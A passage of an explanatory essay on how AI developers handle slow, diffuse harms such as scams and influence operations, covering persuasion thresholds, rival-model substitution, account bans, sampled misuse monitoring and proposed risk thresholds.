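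Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that helps people detect manipulated media, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive, but he didn't argue that the effects would be irreversible. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI and media, thought OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion can be extremely dangerous to a child or to people under an authoritarian government. Her objection suggests that a threshold that counts only national or global damage will miss severe harm to individuals.

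### What a developer can prevent

An AI safety researcher, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, defended OpenAI's decision, saying that persuasion was hard to assess before release and that the risk was vaguer than the risk of a model helping with a chemical weapon. Persuasion can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with a chatbot could lead people to question conspiracy theories, so a developer can't tell from a high persuasion score whether a model will do more harm than good.

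Tests before release are even less informative about aggregate harm. A developer can test whether a model will write a scam message, but not how a million people will use the model over the following year. It could estimate total harm from the model's abilities, the number of users and past rates of misuse. For fraud, that estimate would depend more on how banks and criminals behave than on the test results.

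Rival models also limit what one developer can achieve. Suppose one company's AI is used in 30% of AI-assisted scams, and the company blocks all of them. If nine in ten of the blocked scammers switch to another model that works just as well, these scams fall by only 3%. Open models that anyone can run make switching easier, and scammers rarely need the most advanced models.

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks both take into account which models are already available. OpenAI may relax its safeguards for a tracked risk if a rival has released a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards. It must first confirm that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind may treat the added risk of releasing a model as low if similar models with few safeguards are already available.

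Each of these decisions can be reasonable on its own, but if every developer cites the others as a reason not to tighten its rules, nobody does, and the overall result is bad. Google DeepMind acknowledges that some safeguards lose much of their value unless the whole industry adopts them. The substitution argument is also weaker when the blocked model is clearly better than the alternatives. A scammer who has to use a worse chatbot may deceive fewer people. Switching also takes time, since each new account or piece of software has to be set up.

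### What account bans achieve

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks, including influence operations, scams and cyberattacks, since it began publishing threat reports in February 2024. That is about two networks a month, while the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one network can have thousands of victims and the scammers in those complaints used many companies' tools. Still, investigations on this scale can't catch most small operators, who are more likely to face an automatic refusal or ban.

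OpenAI also estimated that people used ChatGPT to check for scams up to three times as often as others used it to commit them. This is encouraging, but it compares the number of uses, not the money involved. A scammer might use one conversation to write a message that goes to 10,000 people.

In 2025 Anthropic described a business that sold political influence and used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media accounts. Claude decided when each account should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. In June of that year Ben Nimmo, who led OpenAI's investigations, said that using AI had not generally increased engagement with the operations his team had found.

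This fits the evidence that distribution limits propaganda more than writing does. But clumsy operations are easier for developers to find, so the ones they report may be less successful than the ones they miss. Developers also have difficulty measuring an operation's reach, because people see the posts on someone else's platform.

In a case from OpenAI's February 2026 report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later returned for help editing progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The refusal apparently didn't stop the campaign, but OpenAI learned about it and could warn others.

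The Iranian operation had also placed some of its invented stories in real newspapers by the time OpenAI exposed it, before the American midterms. Bans that come after publication can still protect the next target. To find out how much they help, a developer would have to use information from platforms and rival developers to track whether an operation shrinks, moves to another model or carries on as before.

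### Measuring misuse after release

Developers could monitor the total amount of misuse without treating every scam as a potential catastrophe. Each month, a company could examine a random sample of conversations, under strict privacy rules, and publish the share that involved fraud or political deception. If that share rose sharply after a new release, the company would have a reason to tighten its safeguards. This kind of monitoring suits slow harms because the company has time to act on what it finds.

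Such monitoring is difficult when misuse is rare. Suppose 100 in every million conversations involve a scam. An automatic detector that catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent conversations will also produce about 1,000 false alarms. These could include a novelist writing a scammer's dialogue. Fewer than one in ten flagged conversations would be real scams, so people would have to check a sample before the company could publish a reliable figure.

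Sharing reports would help with operations that use several companies' models. Anthropic belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body where developers exchange information about risks, and says the forum announced plans in 2026 to include more outside organisations. Banks would be particularly useful partners against fraud because they see the payments, though not the conversations. A developer might know that an account is writing investment scams without knowing whether anyone paid. Any exchange would need limits on what companies can pass on, because a mistaken report could cause an innocent person to lose both a chatbot account and a bank account.

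Some researchers want firmer limits. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) propose thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including persuasion and manipulation, deception, and socioeconomic disruption. They argue that developers and governments should set "good, not perfect" thresholds now, instead of waiting for complete data, to prevent intolerable harm. They also consider failures that occur in several models at once, which most company frameworks leave out.

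Waiting for perfect data would mean waiting until after the damage, so their general point is sound. But it is easy to set a threshold in the wrong place, as the example of persuasion shows. A developer that had promised to withhold any model more persuasive than the best human debaters would have had to do so by 2026, although nobody has shown that such a model has changed a national election. A threshold that required a confirmed effect on an election might never have applied, because the effect would be small and nearly impossible to detect.

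Google DeepMind's framework contains a possible compromise. In April 2026 the company added "Tracked Capability Levels", with proportionate safeguards, for risks that are significant but less than severe. It has set these levels for weapons and misaligned AI, and says it may add others. A level for manipulation or large-scale fraud would commit the company to testing its models and reviewing the remaining risk before release, without the full safety case it requires for severe harm. OpenAI could take the same approach by restoring persuasion as a subject of research under its framework. Neither step would affect people who run open models on their own computers, where no developer can monitor use or ban an account.
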